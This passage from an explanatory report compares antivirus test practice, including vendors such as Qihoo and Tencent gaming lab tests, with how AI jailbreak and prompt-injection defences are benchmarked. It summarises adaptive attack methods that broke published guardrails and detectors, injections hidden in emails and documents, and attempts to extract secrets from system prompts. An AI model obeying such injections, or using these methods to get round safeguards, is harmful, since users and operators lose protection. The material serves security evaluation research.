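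Vendors still supply many of the samples and still see them before a test. AMTSO asks members to upload at least 200 samples a day in return for full access. Computer emergency response teams, which have no product to sell, contribute between 225 and 800 samples a week, or 1% to 4% of the total. The main improvement over the WildList is that vendors have a sample for hours or days before a test, rather than months.

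After the WildList ended, AMTSO also tried to replace it directly with the ThreatList. It asked reporters to submit only their most prevalent samples and new threats seen in the wild. Testers needed an oversight board's approval to access the list. AMTSO halted the project after trials in 2024 and 2025 and planned to move its main features into the RTTL.

*Virus Bulletin* moved away from the list gradually, as successive versions of its method show.

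| VB100 version | Malware that counted towards the certificate | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | WildList, a few thousand samples | 100% |
| 1.1 | WildList | 99.5% |
| 1.3 | 1,000–2,000 samples recently seen in the wild | 99.5% |
| 1.4 | 1,000–2,000 samples recently seen in the wild | 75%, with grades from D to A+ |

Virus Bulletin's *VB100 certification* page still required products to detect 99.5% of the WildList in August 2021. Version 1.0 had already included fresh samples from the RTTL and the magazine's own collection, but only in a supplementary test that didn't affect the award. A lower pass mark makes sense for samples that vendors haven't had months to study. ESET left the VB100 before the change, in October 2020, after 22 years and 135 tests. It said it wanted its testing to reflect newer threats.

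The test continues in 2026 under version 1.7. Virus Bulletin (2025) tests each product quarterly by default. It checks the samples about a week after collecting the results and discards unsuitable ones. The new method made results somewhat less comparable. Virus Bulletin advises readers in its *VB100 FAQs* not to compare two products' results, partly because it may not have tested them on the samples at the same time.

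Other laboratories test against live threats, such as a web address that is distributing malware that day. They must test all the products within a short time, because the threat may be gone by evening. eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Working Group* (2007) pointed out early on that tests are hard to repeat when each one needs fresh malware.

### The age of public jailbreak and injection suites

Most of the well-known AI suites appeared within about a year. Zou, Wang and colleagues released AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests, in July 2023 with their paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. HarmBench, which covers a wider range of harms and sets a common method for judging answers, followed in February 2024, and JailbreakBench in March. AgentDojo, which hides injections in the emails, files and web pages that a simulated assistant reads, came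 out in June 2024. By December 2026 the newest of these four was two and a half years old. Researchers wrote most of the test cases, so even when the suites were new, they were not a record of what attackers were doing, unlike the WildList.

The suites age differently because some contain only requests and others also contain attacks. AdvBench contains harmful requests in plain words, and a tester adds a jailbreak to each one. Even if a developer has trained a model to refuse those exact requests, a tester can still learn something by applying a new jailbreak. JailbreakBench also stores jailbreak prompts that worked on particular models. Once a developer has those prompts, testing with them mainly shows whether the developer has used them.

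Attack strings reach developers in several ways. Companies that train models collect text from the web, including code repositories and research papers, so a model may be trained on a published jailbreak by accident. Developers also collect jailbreaks deliberately and train models to refuse them. Vendors of protection products need example attacks for their filters, and free public collections are the obvious source.

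None of this is cheating. Vendors did the same with WildCore, and it helped their customers. Most viruses made near-exact copies of themselves, so a signature for the listed sample stopped the same virus on everyone's computer. But a jailbreak has no fixed form, and an attacker can reword it in a minute. The attacks in Zou and colleagues' paper were odd strings of characters, generated by a program, that made several chatbots answer harmful requests. The researchers warned the companies before publication, and *Wired* reported in August 2023 that the companies had blocked the published strings but had no general way to stop such attacks. A test with the original strings would have recorded a large improvement in security, although an attacker could have generated new strings with the program and would have noticed little difference.

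Test set leakage is likely to make scores more misleading in AI testing than it did in antivirus testing. An antivirus product that detected known viruses at least protected users from them, but a model that resists known jailbreaks may resist only one wording of each.

Maintainers have refreshed some suites. AgentDojo's developers designed it so that others could add tasks and attacks, and have issued corrected versions. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published an extension with new goals for the attacker, such as running malicious code on the user's machine. JailbreakBench accepts new attacks from other researchers. AdvBench still consists of its 2023 requests, some of which also appear in newer suites, including JailbreakBench. A suite's contents can therefore be older than its publication date suggests, as with the repackaged copy of HackAPrompt that HiddenLayer found.

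SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, which OpenAI helped select in August 2024. About 18 months later, in February 2026, OpenAI took the unusual step of saying that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (September 2026) recounts in "SWE-bench Verified". Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

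Programming problems are only loosely comparable to security tests, because they don't go out of date when attackers change their methods. A leaked set of jailbreaks is losing relevance as well as secrecy, so it may need replacing sooner. The second fault, wrong answers in the test, matters just as much, and people outside the project can find them only if the test is public.

### Remedies and what they cost

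The simplest remedy is to keep the test cases private. In the 1990s, the antivirus certifier ICSA required products to detect 90% of a second set of viruses that it didn't disclose, besides those on the WildList. Bontchev asked why the set was secret, how many viruses it contained and how ICSA had chosen them. A tester can answer all three questions without revealing any attacks, and can let an outside auditor read the cases and check the labels. But readers still have to trust the auditor, and other laboratories can't repeat the test.

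A private set also becomes less private with use. When a tester sends a jailbreak to a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives a copy. A contract can forbid the developer to keep it, but the tester can't easily check whether the developer has complied. Testers reveal cases through feedback too. Under version 1.3 of the VB100 rules, Virus Bulletin gave vendors the fingerprints of the samples their products had missed and could supply the files on request. Vendors need that evidence to dispute a result, but after a few rounds they may have most of the difficult cases. Virus Bulletin therefore reserved the right to postpone a test until it had new samples if troubleshooting had revealed the old ones.

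Rotation means replacing some or all of the test cases in each round. It keeps a set current and limits the damage from leaks, but makes scores hard to compare over time. Suppose a product stops 80% of attacks in spring and 70% in autumn. The product may have become worse, or the autumn attacks may have been harder. Running the spring version against the autumn attacks would distinguish between these explanations. A laboratory can often do this with software it has stored, but seldom with an online service, whose operator may have replaced the old version.

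A tester can also write a program that generates cases, for example by combining a list of harmful goals with many disguises and hiding places. The program picks combinations using a starting number, called a seed. If the tester keeps the seed secret until after the test and then publishes it, anyone with the program can recreate the same cases. This makes the test easier to reproduce than one that uses a private set. But a vendor with the program can generate a million examples to train its filter, so the test measures resistance to that program's style of attack. The tester must also confirm that the generated attacks work, which is harder for thousands of cases than for 200.

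Delayed release may be the best compromise for a public body. Before the test, the tester publishes a fingerprint of the whole set that doesn't reveal its contents. When the next set is ready, the tester publishes the old one. Outsiders can then use the fingerprint to check that nobody altered the set after seeing the results, and they can look for bad labels and broken attacks. But they find any errors only after people have acted on the scores. The released set remains useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability, which is how Hyndman thought testers should use the WildList.

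Marx and Dessmann proposed freezing the product instead of hiding the attacks. A laboratory would store a copy of each product at the end of May and test it against the verified May list when that came out in July. The laboratory would have time to check its samples, and the vendor couldn't use that time to prepare. *Virus Bulletin* ran a similar test for years, cutting each product off from the internet and trying it on malware collected over the following ten days. It then retired the test, saying that its relevance had gradually declined. Products had come to depend on their vendors' servers, as the offline scores in AV-Comparatives' 2026 test also show, so testing them without a connection no longer reflected how customers used them.

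Freezing should work well for AI models with downloadable weights, because a tester can store the weights and try new jailbreaks on them months later. It won't work for most commercial chatbots and cloud-based filters unless their operators agree to keep old versions available. Even then, the new jailbreaks would be a static test that omits the adaptive attacks a determined attacker would try.

### NSS Labs' secret cases and AMTSO's open question

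On 28 April 2026, NSS Labs (2026) announced a method for testing AI protection products with hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors don't get "full visibility into test cases in advance", so that they can't configure their products for the test. The company invited vendors and customers to comment on the method until 15 May.

Opening the method to comment while hiding the cases is sensible because it lets people debate what the test should cover without learning the answers. But the word "full" in the announcement leaves room for vendors to see some of the cases, and the announcement doesn't give the proportion. Readers also can't learn much from the number of variations unless they know how many distinct attacks those variations are based on. NSS Labs could publish both figures without weakening the test.

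AMTSO's guidelines on agentic products leave open how testers might safely publish standard payloads, the instructions an attacker plants. A shared set would let laboratories compare results, as the WildList did. Antivirus researchers controlled dangerous samples by limiting who could have them. In 1999, for example, the WildList Organization supplied its viruses only to a small group it trusted, a policy Bontchev supported because a careless tester might release one. Payloads are much harder to contain because they are short pieces of text, and anyone who has read one can pass it on.

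Laboratories could use payloads that ask for something harmless but easy to check, such as sending an invented customer record to an address that the tester controls. They could agree on and publish the goal, the setting and the check, while each keeps its own wording secret. If they published the wording as well, vendors could add it to their filters within days, and the payloads would then show only that a product is switched on, as the EICAR file does.

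## Testing against attacks the defence has not seen

Fresh or secret test cases keep vendors from preparing for particular attacks. But a fixed set can't show how well a defence works against someone who studies it to find a way around it. Antivirus testers who wanted to measure protection against unknown malware either stopped updating a product and waited for new malware to appear, or had new malware made for the test. AI researchers have gone further by letting the attacker revise an attack after seeing how the defence responds. Many defences that stopped nearly every attack on a public list have failed these tests.

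### Retrospective tests

In a retrospective test, which *Virus Bulletin* ran for years, testers freeze a product and then run it on malware that appeared after the freeze. The vendor cannot have written signatures for these files, so any detection must come from general rules, emulation or behaviour monitoring. The samples are real malware, so testers do not have to create any.

Deciding how long to wait is difficult. In *Ethics and Virus Testing*, Seltzer (2006) recalls running such a test for *PC Magazine* and admits that the freeze was too short to collect enough malware. If a laboratory can find and check 200 new samples a week, a one-week freeze gives it 200 samples and a 13-week freeze gives it 2,600. But by the end of the longer test, customers have had three months of updates, so the result describes a version they no longer run. A tester can reduce this trade-off by reporting detection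 separately for each week after the freeze.

Retrospective tests also favour obscure products. Criminals could buy the popular products and rework a file until none of them detected it. New malware was therefore already adapted to evade those products, and a product the criminals had ignored could score well without being any better than the popular ones.

### The Consumer Reports dispute

In August 2006 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* announced that it had tested 12 antivirus products with 5,500 new virus variants. Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) quotes the magazine as saying the variants came from "six categories of known viruses".

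Accounts differ on who made the variants. The magazine wrote that "we created" them. Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses* reports that the publisher, Consumers Union, hired an outside laboratory to make them. Hawes (2006), in *Respecting the testing*, identifies the supplier as the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators and adds that its president, Avi Rubin, dissociated himself from the tests. Most likely, the consultancy made the variants at the magazine's request.

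Nearly all antivirus companies objected. Igor Muttik of McAfee warned that new viruses could leak and cause serious trouble. David Emm of Kaspersky said there were already plenty of real viruses to test with. Hawes, writing for *Virus Bulletin*, pointed out that analysts would eventually have to process thousands of extra files, and said that creating viruses was never justified. In *How Do You Test Anti-Virus For Unknown Virus Detection?* (2006), a press release that also promotes the company's own product, ESET asked how the magazine could know that its variants resembled what users would meet.

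Evon Beckford of Consumers Union replied that most virus writers, especially inexperienced ones, modify an existing virus, so variants were a realistic test. Beckford also argued that products needed to predict new threats because signatures never arrive instantly. Peter Firstbrook, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the vendors "ridiculous" and said that catching known viruses proved little. Seltzer thought the danger of a leak was exaggerated, since there was no notorious case of test malware escaping. Seltzer added that the industry respected researchers who wrote working exploits for software flaws, although such exploits had done far more harm.

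Emm's objection misses the purpose of the test, because vendors already had the existing viruses. Retrospective testing, which Hawes recommended, is a better answer. According to Hawes, the magazine did not explain which viruses the variants were based on or how anyone had checked them. This was the most serious fault, and the magazine could have fixed it. If some of the 5,500 variants no longer worked, products were right to ignore them, as with the truncated worm in the earlier example.

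AMTSO was founded two years later. Its *Issues Involved in the "Creation" of Samples for Testing* (2016), first issued in 2009, discusses the problems of making samples. AMTSO's 2026 guidelines on agentic products allow test cases that the tester has written.

The old taboo against writing new attacks for tests makes less sense for AI. An instruction planted in a simulated mailbox doesn't normally copy itself onto other computers, and a tester who uses only existing attacks will miss most of what an attacker could write. Publishing attacks that work is still risky. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Attacker Moves Second* that others could misuse their attack program, but argue that withholding it would be worse because developers would keep releasing defences that only look secure.

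### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The 5,500 variants were new to the products, but the test was still static because the testers did not revise the variants in response to the results.

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attack. The first used a model's internal calculations to choose better wording. The second used a language model that had been rewarded during training for writing successful attacks. The third used a search program in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

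| Defence | What it does | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Remind the model which text to obey | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
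| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated assistant described earlier, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two reminder defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

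The result is strong evidence that a low score on a static test is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, but weaker evidence about ordinary attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. Their attack program also had access to each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often doesn't. They think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

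### Attackers who know less

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker that needs fewer resources. The attacker has no information about which defence is running and receives only the success rate of each injection. A language model starts from existing attacks, proposes reasons why some worked better than others, and writes a new one, with six rounds per target. Each injection also has to work across different user requests, because someone who plants text on a web page can't know what its readers will ask their assistants to do.

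The table gives some of the results for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, over 389 test cases. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Static attack succeeded | AutoDojo succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
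| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard had looked perfect against the static attack because it removes sentences that read like commands, and that attack consists of commands. AutoDojo's injections could pass as ordinary contents of a document, so PIGuard left them in. They worked best when the user had let the document determine the task, for example by asking the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list. In those cases, PIGuard let through 54% of the attacks, compared with 17% when the user had spelled out the whole task. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases.

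In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the static attack. With no defence, its success rate was 6 points lower on GPT-4o-mini and almost 16 points lower on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blunt commands work well on an agent that obeys them, and subtler wording only makes the attack less effective. Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to return a newly written injection, even if an old one had worked better, because they wanted to measure what the rewriting added. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the better guide to risk.

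The choice of model matters as much as the choice of defence. The static attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any product would look excellent when tested on that model.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising reports, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its adaptive attacker made the next injection less conspicuous if the defence had caught the last one, and more forceful if the model had ignored it. Against the defence PISanitizer, a stock attack that combines several well-known tricks succeeded 4% of the time, and the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time. Against PIGuard, the rates were 22% and 79%.

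These results had exceptions. Against DataFilter, the adaptive attack did worse than the stock one on several sets of long documents. On one set of questions, it succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 11% for the stock attack. Only Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but it did so by rejecting so much harmless material that the average score for ordinary work fell from 74% to 15%, which would make it useless in most products.

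### When the comparison isn't fair

Some of the gap between static and adaptive results comes from the number of tries each attacker gets. The adaptive attacker in PIArena tries many versions of an injection and stops at the first success, while the static attack gets one try per case. Even an attacker that learned nothing would do better with more tries. To isolate the effect of adapting, a tester should give a non-adaptive attacker the same number of tries, with varied wording.

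*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, both undefended and with each of seven defences. Averaged across these setups, the success rate of the most successful attack was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the static attacks were run on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running everything on all 420 would have taken too many resources.

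The choice of subset alone could account for a large difference. Suppose a static attack succeeds in 91 of the 420 cases, or 21.7%. If the tester picks 40 cases from those 91, the same attack will score about 100%. The subset that He and colleagues used was probably less extreme, but the 20-point gap still mixes the effect of adapting the attack with the effect of choosing easier targets. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have separated the two effects with little extra work.

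Static scores can rank products in the wrong order. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of training a model to ignore injected text. The first trains the model's answers and the second trains its internal activity. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, static attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first method and 29.6% against the second. An adaptive attacker, trained against each defended model, succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first and 37.0% against the second. A buyer who relied on the static test would have chosen the defence that did worse against the adaptive attacker. The adaptive test used different tasks, so the change of attack may not explain the whole reversal. Shah and colleagues also favour the second method.

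### Defences that held

CaMeL and ROPE resisted AutoDojo because neither depends on recognising an attack. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out, while the other processes untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Before each action, the system checks where the details came from, so however a stranger's invoice is worded, its account number can't become the destination of a payment unless the rules allow it.

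With CaMeL, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, and someone has to write rules for every new application. ROPE, which tracks the origin of sensitive details in a similar way, lowered task completion by only 7 points. Several of AutoDojo's developers also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. However, some of them also worked on PIGuard and still reported its failure.

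A simpler defence held up in a test by Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as an access token, into a model's instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them, with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, with more than 20,000 attacks. The five single defences that relied on the prompt or screened the input all eventually failed. An output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions, never leaked a secret. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in the filter's stress test, but the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would total 30,000.

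The zero is weak evidence because the filter and the scoring program search for almost the same text, so the filter could hardly fail. The filter searches for the literal text of the instructions, and the scoring program counts a leak only if it finds the literal secrets, the assistant's name or a run of words from the instructions. Both would have missed a secret that the model gave away in an altered form. The test does show that an attacker can't use persuasion to disable a check written in ordinary code. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

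When the researchers in the same study combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret is worth 0.3. No secret got out in recognisable form, even though the main defences had each failed alone. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports a similar result, on a very small scale, for his own open-source tool. Adaptive inputs cut one detector's catches from 19 out of 20 to none. In a separate run that defeated another detector, the full set of detectors still caught all 20. Nasr and colleagues, however, got past combined detectors, so combining defences seems to make attacks harder but not impossible.

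He and colleagues also report success with their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check each action against the user's request. In their tests, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their inventors' tests, so RETA's results are a reason to test it independently rather than rely on it.

### One success in many tries

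An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, and the chance of at least one success rises with the number of tries, as it does over repeated runs of a test case. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
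| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A prompt injection attacker can spread attempts across many people. Sending the same email to 100 assistants, each with a 1% chance of obeying it, also gives the attacker a 63% chance of at least one victim.

Tries are seldom fully independent, though. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every case has a 1% chance on each try, or that the attack always works in one case out of 100 and never works in the rest. After 100 tries at each case, the attacker will have succeeded in about 63% of cases in the first situation and 1% in the second. A tester should measure success after 1, 10 and 100 tries instead of calculating the later figures from the first.

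Readers also need to know what counts as an attempt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, and 30% for at least one success in four attempts. Four attempts with a 5% chance each could produce a success in at most 20% of cases, however they were related, so the two figures must be based on different counts. The attack also uses a language model to test and revise versions of an injection on the target before settling on one, so four attempts can involve far more than four messages.

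Deep and colleagues' results show that how secure a defence appears depends heavily on when the tester stops. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, every prompt-based defence had leaked something, but none had reached the researchers' threshold for a critical leak, roughly equivalent to revealing all three secrets. The weakest reached it in round 39 and the strongest in round 277, after about 2,770 attacks. Scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a low score early in testing did not indicate that a defence would last.

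A defender can also track repeated attempts. Munirathinam's tool records suspicious inputs from each source, and after ten near misses it blocks a further input that it would otherwise have let through. Companies can suspend accounts or limit how fast a user sends requests. Testers miss the effect of these defences if they reset the product before every attack, and they assume that nobody is monitoring the account if they allow it unlimited tries. They should choose the assumption that fits the product and report it.

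### Cost, skill and attack budgets

Adaptive tests take a lot of resources because the tester has to run the attack afresh against every product. For this reason, He and colleagues cut their test to 40 cases. Ma and colleagues ran their second benchmark on only two of their five models, and did not repeat their runs to measure how much the results varied.

The outcome also depends on who is attacking. Hofer and colleagues found that more capable models wrote more effective injections, and that some models with strong safety training refused to write them at all. A tester could therefore record a low success rate only because the attacking model refused. On one set of tasks, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time. This shows that a defence can survive a good automated attack and still be breakable. It doesn't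 show that a typical human attacker is better than the program, because hundreds of people could put in far more effort than one program.

Different attackers make results hard to compare. PIGuard let through 71% of adaptive attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study, 79% in PIArena, and between 0.8% and 28% in AutoDojo's main tests, depending on the model it was protecting. These figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks, models and attackers. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing even the rates within their own study.

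Testers usually set an attack budget, a fixed allowance that is the same for every product. The budget should specify the number of tries, the model that writes the attacks, what the attacker knows about the defence, what it sees after each try, and how much computing power or human time it may use. AutoDojo allows six revisions by a named model that sees only how often each injection worked. Another laboratory can repeat that test, which would be hard to do with a competition of 500 people.

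Ma and colleagues also tested how much these choices mattered, using PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded 26.0% of the time with two revisions, 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve. With two other attacking models, it succeeded 26.2% and 24.9% of the time, so the result was fairly stable, at least for this defence. Telling the attacker why each injection had failed, and showing it PIGuard's scores, lowered the rate to 23.4%, because the attacking model focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored. Testers therefore can't assume that the attacker with the most information is the most dangerous.

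A budget can also favour one style of attack. Attackers that need long training did poorly under AutoDojo's allowance. They did much better when Ma and colleagues gave them the training described in the attackers' own papers, although AutoDojo still beat them against eight defences. Tests with a small budget may also be a poor guide to what a criminal with a larger one could do. Reporting results at several budgets would solve much of both problems. A product that stops everything at 10 tries but little at 1,000 may suit a company that limits users to a few requests a day, but may be a poor choice for one that can't set such a limit.

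Running the static test first saves money, because a product that fails against attacks anyone can download doesn't need an expensive adaptive test to show that it is weak. Testers can then run the adaptive test on the products that pass. Bontchev used the WildList in the same way, to rule products out. Testers should change the adaptive test's attacker from time to time, since a vendor could otherwise train its product against that one program. Nasr and colleagues also warn against treating their attacks as a target.

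### Is there a defence that always works?

No adaptive test can prove that a defence is secure, because a better attacker may later break it. Apostol Vassilev of NIST argued in 2026 that more testing alone would not solve this problem, because some input will get past any fixed, finite set of guardrails.

The argument rules out a certificate saying that a product stops every possible attack. But it concerns only whether a successful attack exists, not how long someone would need to find one, so an attack that takes ten tries counts the same as one that takes ten million. Guardrails can still be useful, since each one may remove many of the easy attacks. Getting past a guardrail also doesn't always cause harm. For example, an agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, even if an attacker persuades the agent to try.

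In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved a similar result for antivirus software, showing that no program can correctly identify every possible virus. People kept buying the software, with good reason, because most of them faced viruses that it could identify. Neither Cohen's proof nor Vassilev's argument helps a buyer compare products. To choose between a guardrail that fails on the tenth try and one that fails on the ten-thousandth, a buyer needs test results that include the number of tries.

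## Finding products tuned or altered for the test

Even a careful test misleads buyers if the laboratory's copy of a product works differently from theirs, or if the vendor has tuned the product to the test so that its score rises more than the protection users get. This can happen in four ways, some of which can be honest.

A vendor can submit a different build, or version, of its program from the one customers get. This is deceptive unless it is disclosed in the published result. For example, testing an unreleased beta is fine if readers know it is a beta.

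A vendor can also submit the normal program with different settings. Products often ship with slow or intrusive features switched off, and the vendor may want to show what those features can do. This is honest if the report names the settings and customers can choose them. But most people never change the defaults, so the result won't apply to them.

A product can recognise that it is being tested, perhaps from the names of the tester's files, and change its behaviour. This is hard to defend if it affects the score. Recognising the test only to keep the laboratory's samples out of the vendor's infection statistics would be harmless.

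Finally, a vendor can learn the test cases and update the product for all users, as antivirus vendors did with the WildList samples. This isn't deceptive in itself.

### Qihoo 360

Early in 2015, products from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 rose from the middle of the rankings to the top. According to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, Qihoo tied with Bitdefender and Kaspersky for first place in one AV-TEST round.

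On 20 April, an anonymous writer asked in a Chinese-language article how AV-Comparatives could tolerate Qihoo's cheating. The writer claimed to be independent, but the article appeared on a publishing platform run by Baidu, one of Qihoo's rivals. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He Yini, 2015) cites sources who said the article prompted the laboratories' investigation. A week later, AV-Comparatives announced that an unnamed vendor had submitted a product "specifically engineered for the major testing labs", and TJP (2015) copied the notice to ESET's user forum. On 30 April, the laboratories named Qihoo in a joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*.

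Qihoo's product had four detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. In every version that Qihoo submitted, the engine it licensed from Bitdefender was on and its own engine, QVM, was off. In the versions generally available in its main markets, as far as the laboratories could tell, QVM was on and the Bitdefender engine was off. The laboratories said this gave customers considerably less protection and probably more false positives. Qihoo confirmed that it had made other changes for the tests, such as detecting cracked software and sending the product's queries to servers closer to the laboratories.

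The three laboratories withdrew all of Qihoo's awards for 2015. AV-Comparatives also suspended the company from its main public tests for the year, as its representative wrote in a forum thread started by c2d (2015).

Qihoo 360 replied in its English statement that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product, and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it left Bitdefender's engine off for the public because most of its users had slow computers. It also argued that the laboratories treated popular Chinese software add-ons as malware, and that every Chinese vendor modified its products for foreign tests. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that Qihoo then left the tests, calling their standards outdated.

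Some evidence supports the claim that Qihoo declared its configuration. In a discussion started by FleischmannTV (2015) on the Wilders Security forum, a user quoted an AV-Comparatives report saying that Qihoo's entry used Bitdefender's engine and not QVM. AV-Comparatives therefore seems to have known what it was testing. But according to the joint statement, Qihoo admitted only after several requests that its users got a different default. Readers needed that fact more than the name of the engine. The complaint about Chinese add-ons, even if fair, doesn't explain why Qihoo needed another company's engine for the tests.

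Accounts also differ on where the laboratories got the software. Computerworld reported that Qihoo supplied it because its products were hard to find outside China. AV-Comparatives' representative said on the Wilders forum that nearly all testers accept only publicly available products. Both accounts may be partly right, since the joint statement says that Qihoo had posted some of the test versions on "ostensibly public sections" of its websites. A tester could have downloaded the product from Qihoo's own site without getting the version that most customers used.

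Separate, labelled certificates were an honest way to show what the extra engines could do. In October 2017, AV-TEST issued one for Qihoo's product with its default engine and another for the same product with engines from Avira and Bitdefender.

### Tencent

When the laboratories questioned Qihoo, it accused Baidu and another rival, Tencent, of submitting altered products too. The laboratories found markers containing the names of test laboratories in both companies' software, and similar markers in Qihoo's. They found no evidence that the markers gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and accepted the two companies' reasons for them.

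Within days, AV-TEST found a different problem in Tencent's software. Besides protection, AV-TEST measures how much a product slows down a computer, and Tencent's results had improved sharply from one month to the next. In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, says that Tencent's scanner skipped every program used in the speed test. It recognised them from a list of file names, which included some programs that few people use and grew each month to include exactly the programs in the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, the product became much slower.

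Renaming the files was a good check because it changed only their names. A scanner can legitimately save time by skipping files whose contents it has already verified, but it would have been just as fast after the renaming. Tencent's method also weakened its protection, since malware with a name on the list could escape scanning.

Tencent probably learned which programs to list from the tests. John Hawes, by then Virus Bulletin's chief of operations, said in The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* that the product sent so much data back to Tencent that little about a test could stay secret.

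Unlike Qihoo, Tencent gave its customers the same software as the laboratories. In *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (He Yini, 2015), Tencent manager Wu Bo made this point and said it was worth giving up "minimal security for remarkable performance improvement". Users got that improvement only for programs on the list, and the laboratories judged the benefit to normal users to be minimal. The trade might have been reasonable if users had got the improvement more generally.

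The three laboratories said they would withdraw all affected awards from 2015. According to Wu, AV-Comparatives let Tencent keep its awards because the problem had not affected AV-Comparatives' tests. Tencent announced that it would take legal action against AV-TEST.

Some people blamed the test. In the comments on Cluley (2015), *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, a reader who had worked on antivirus software 25 years earlier pointed out that a tester could randomise file names in seconds. Testers should do this, but a weak test doesn't excuse a vendor for taking a shortcut that puts customers at risk.

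AMTSO's board supported withdrawing awards and naming offenders. AMTSO's *Why we cannot tolerate unethical behavior in the anti-malware industry* compared the situation to buying a car for its safety rating and finding that it has no airbag. The comparison suits Qihoo better than Tencent, whose customers got the same product as the testers.

A product might detect that it is being tested from file names. It might also detect this from hours of scanning nothing but malware, so AV-Comparatives (2020) mixes harmless files with the malicious ones and tests both in the same way.

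### Copied detections

An antivirus vendor can also improve its score by copying other vendors' verdicts. When testers chose samples that other products had flagged, a vendor that correctly ignored a harmless file could lose marks, so it had a reason to flag the file too.

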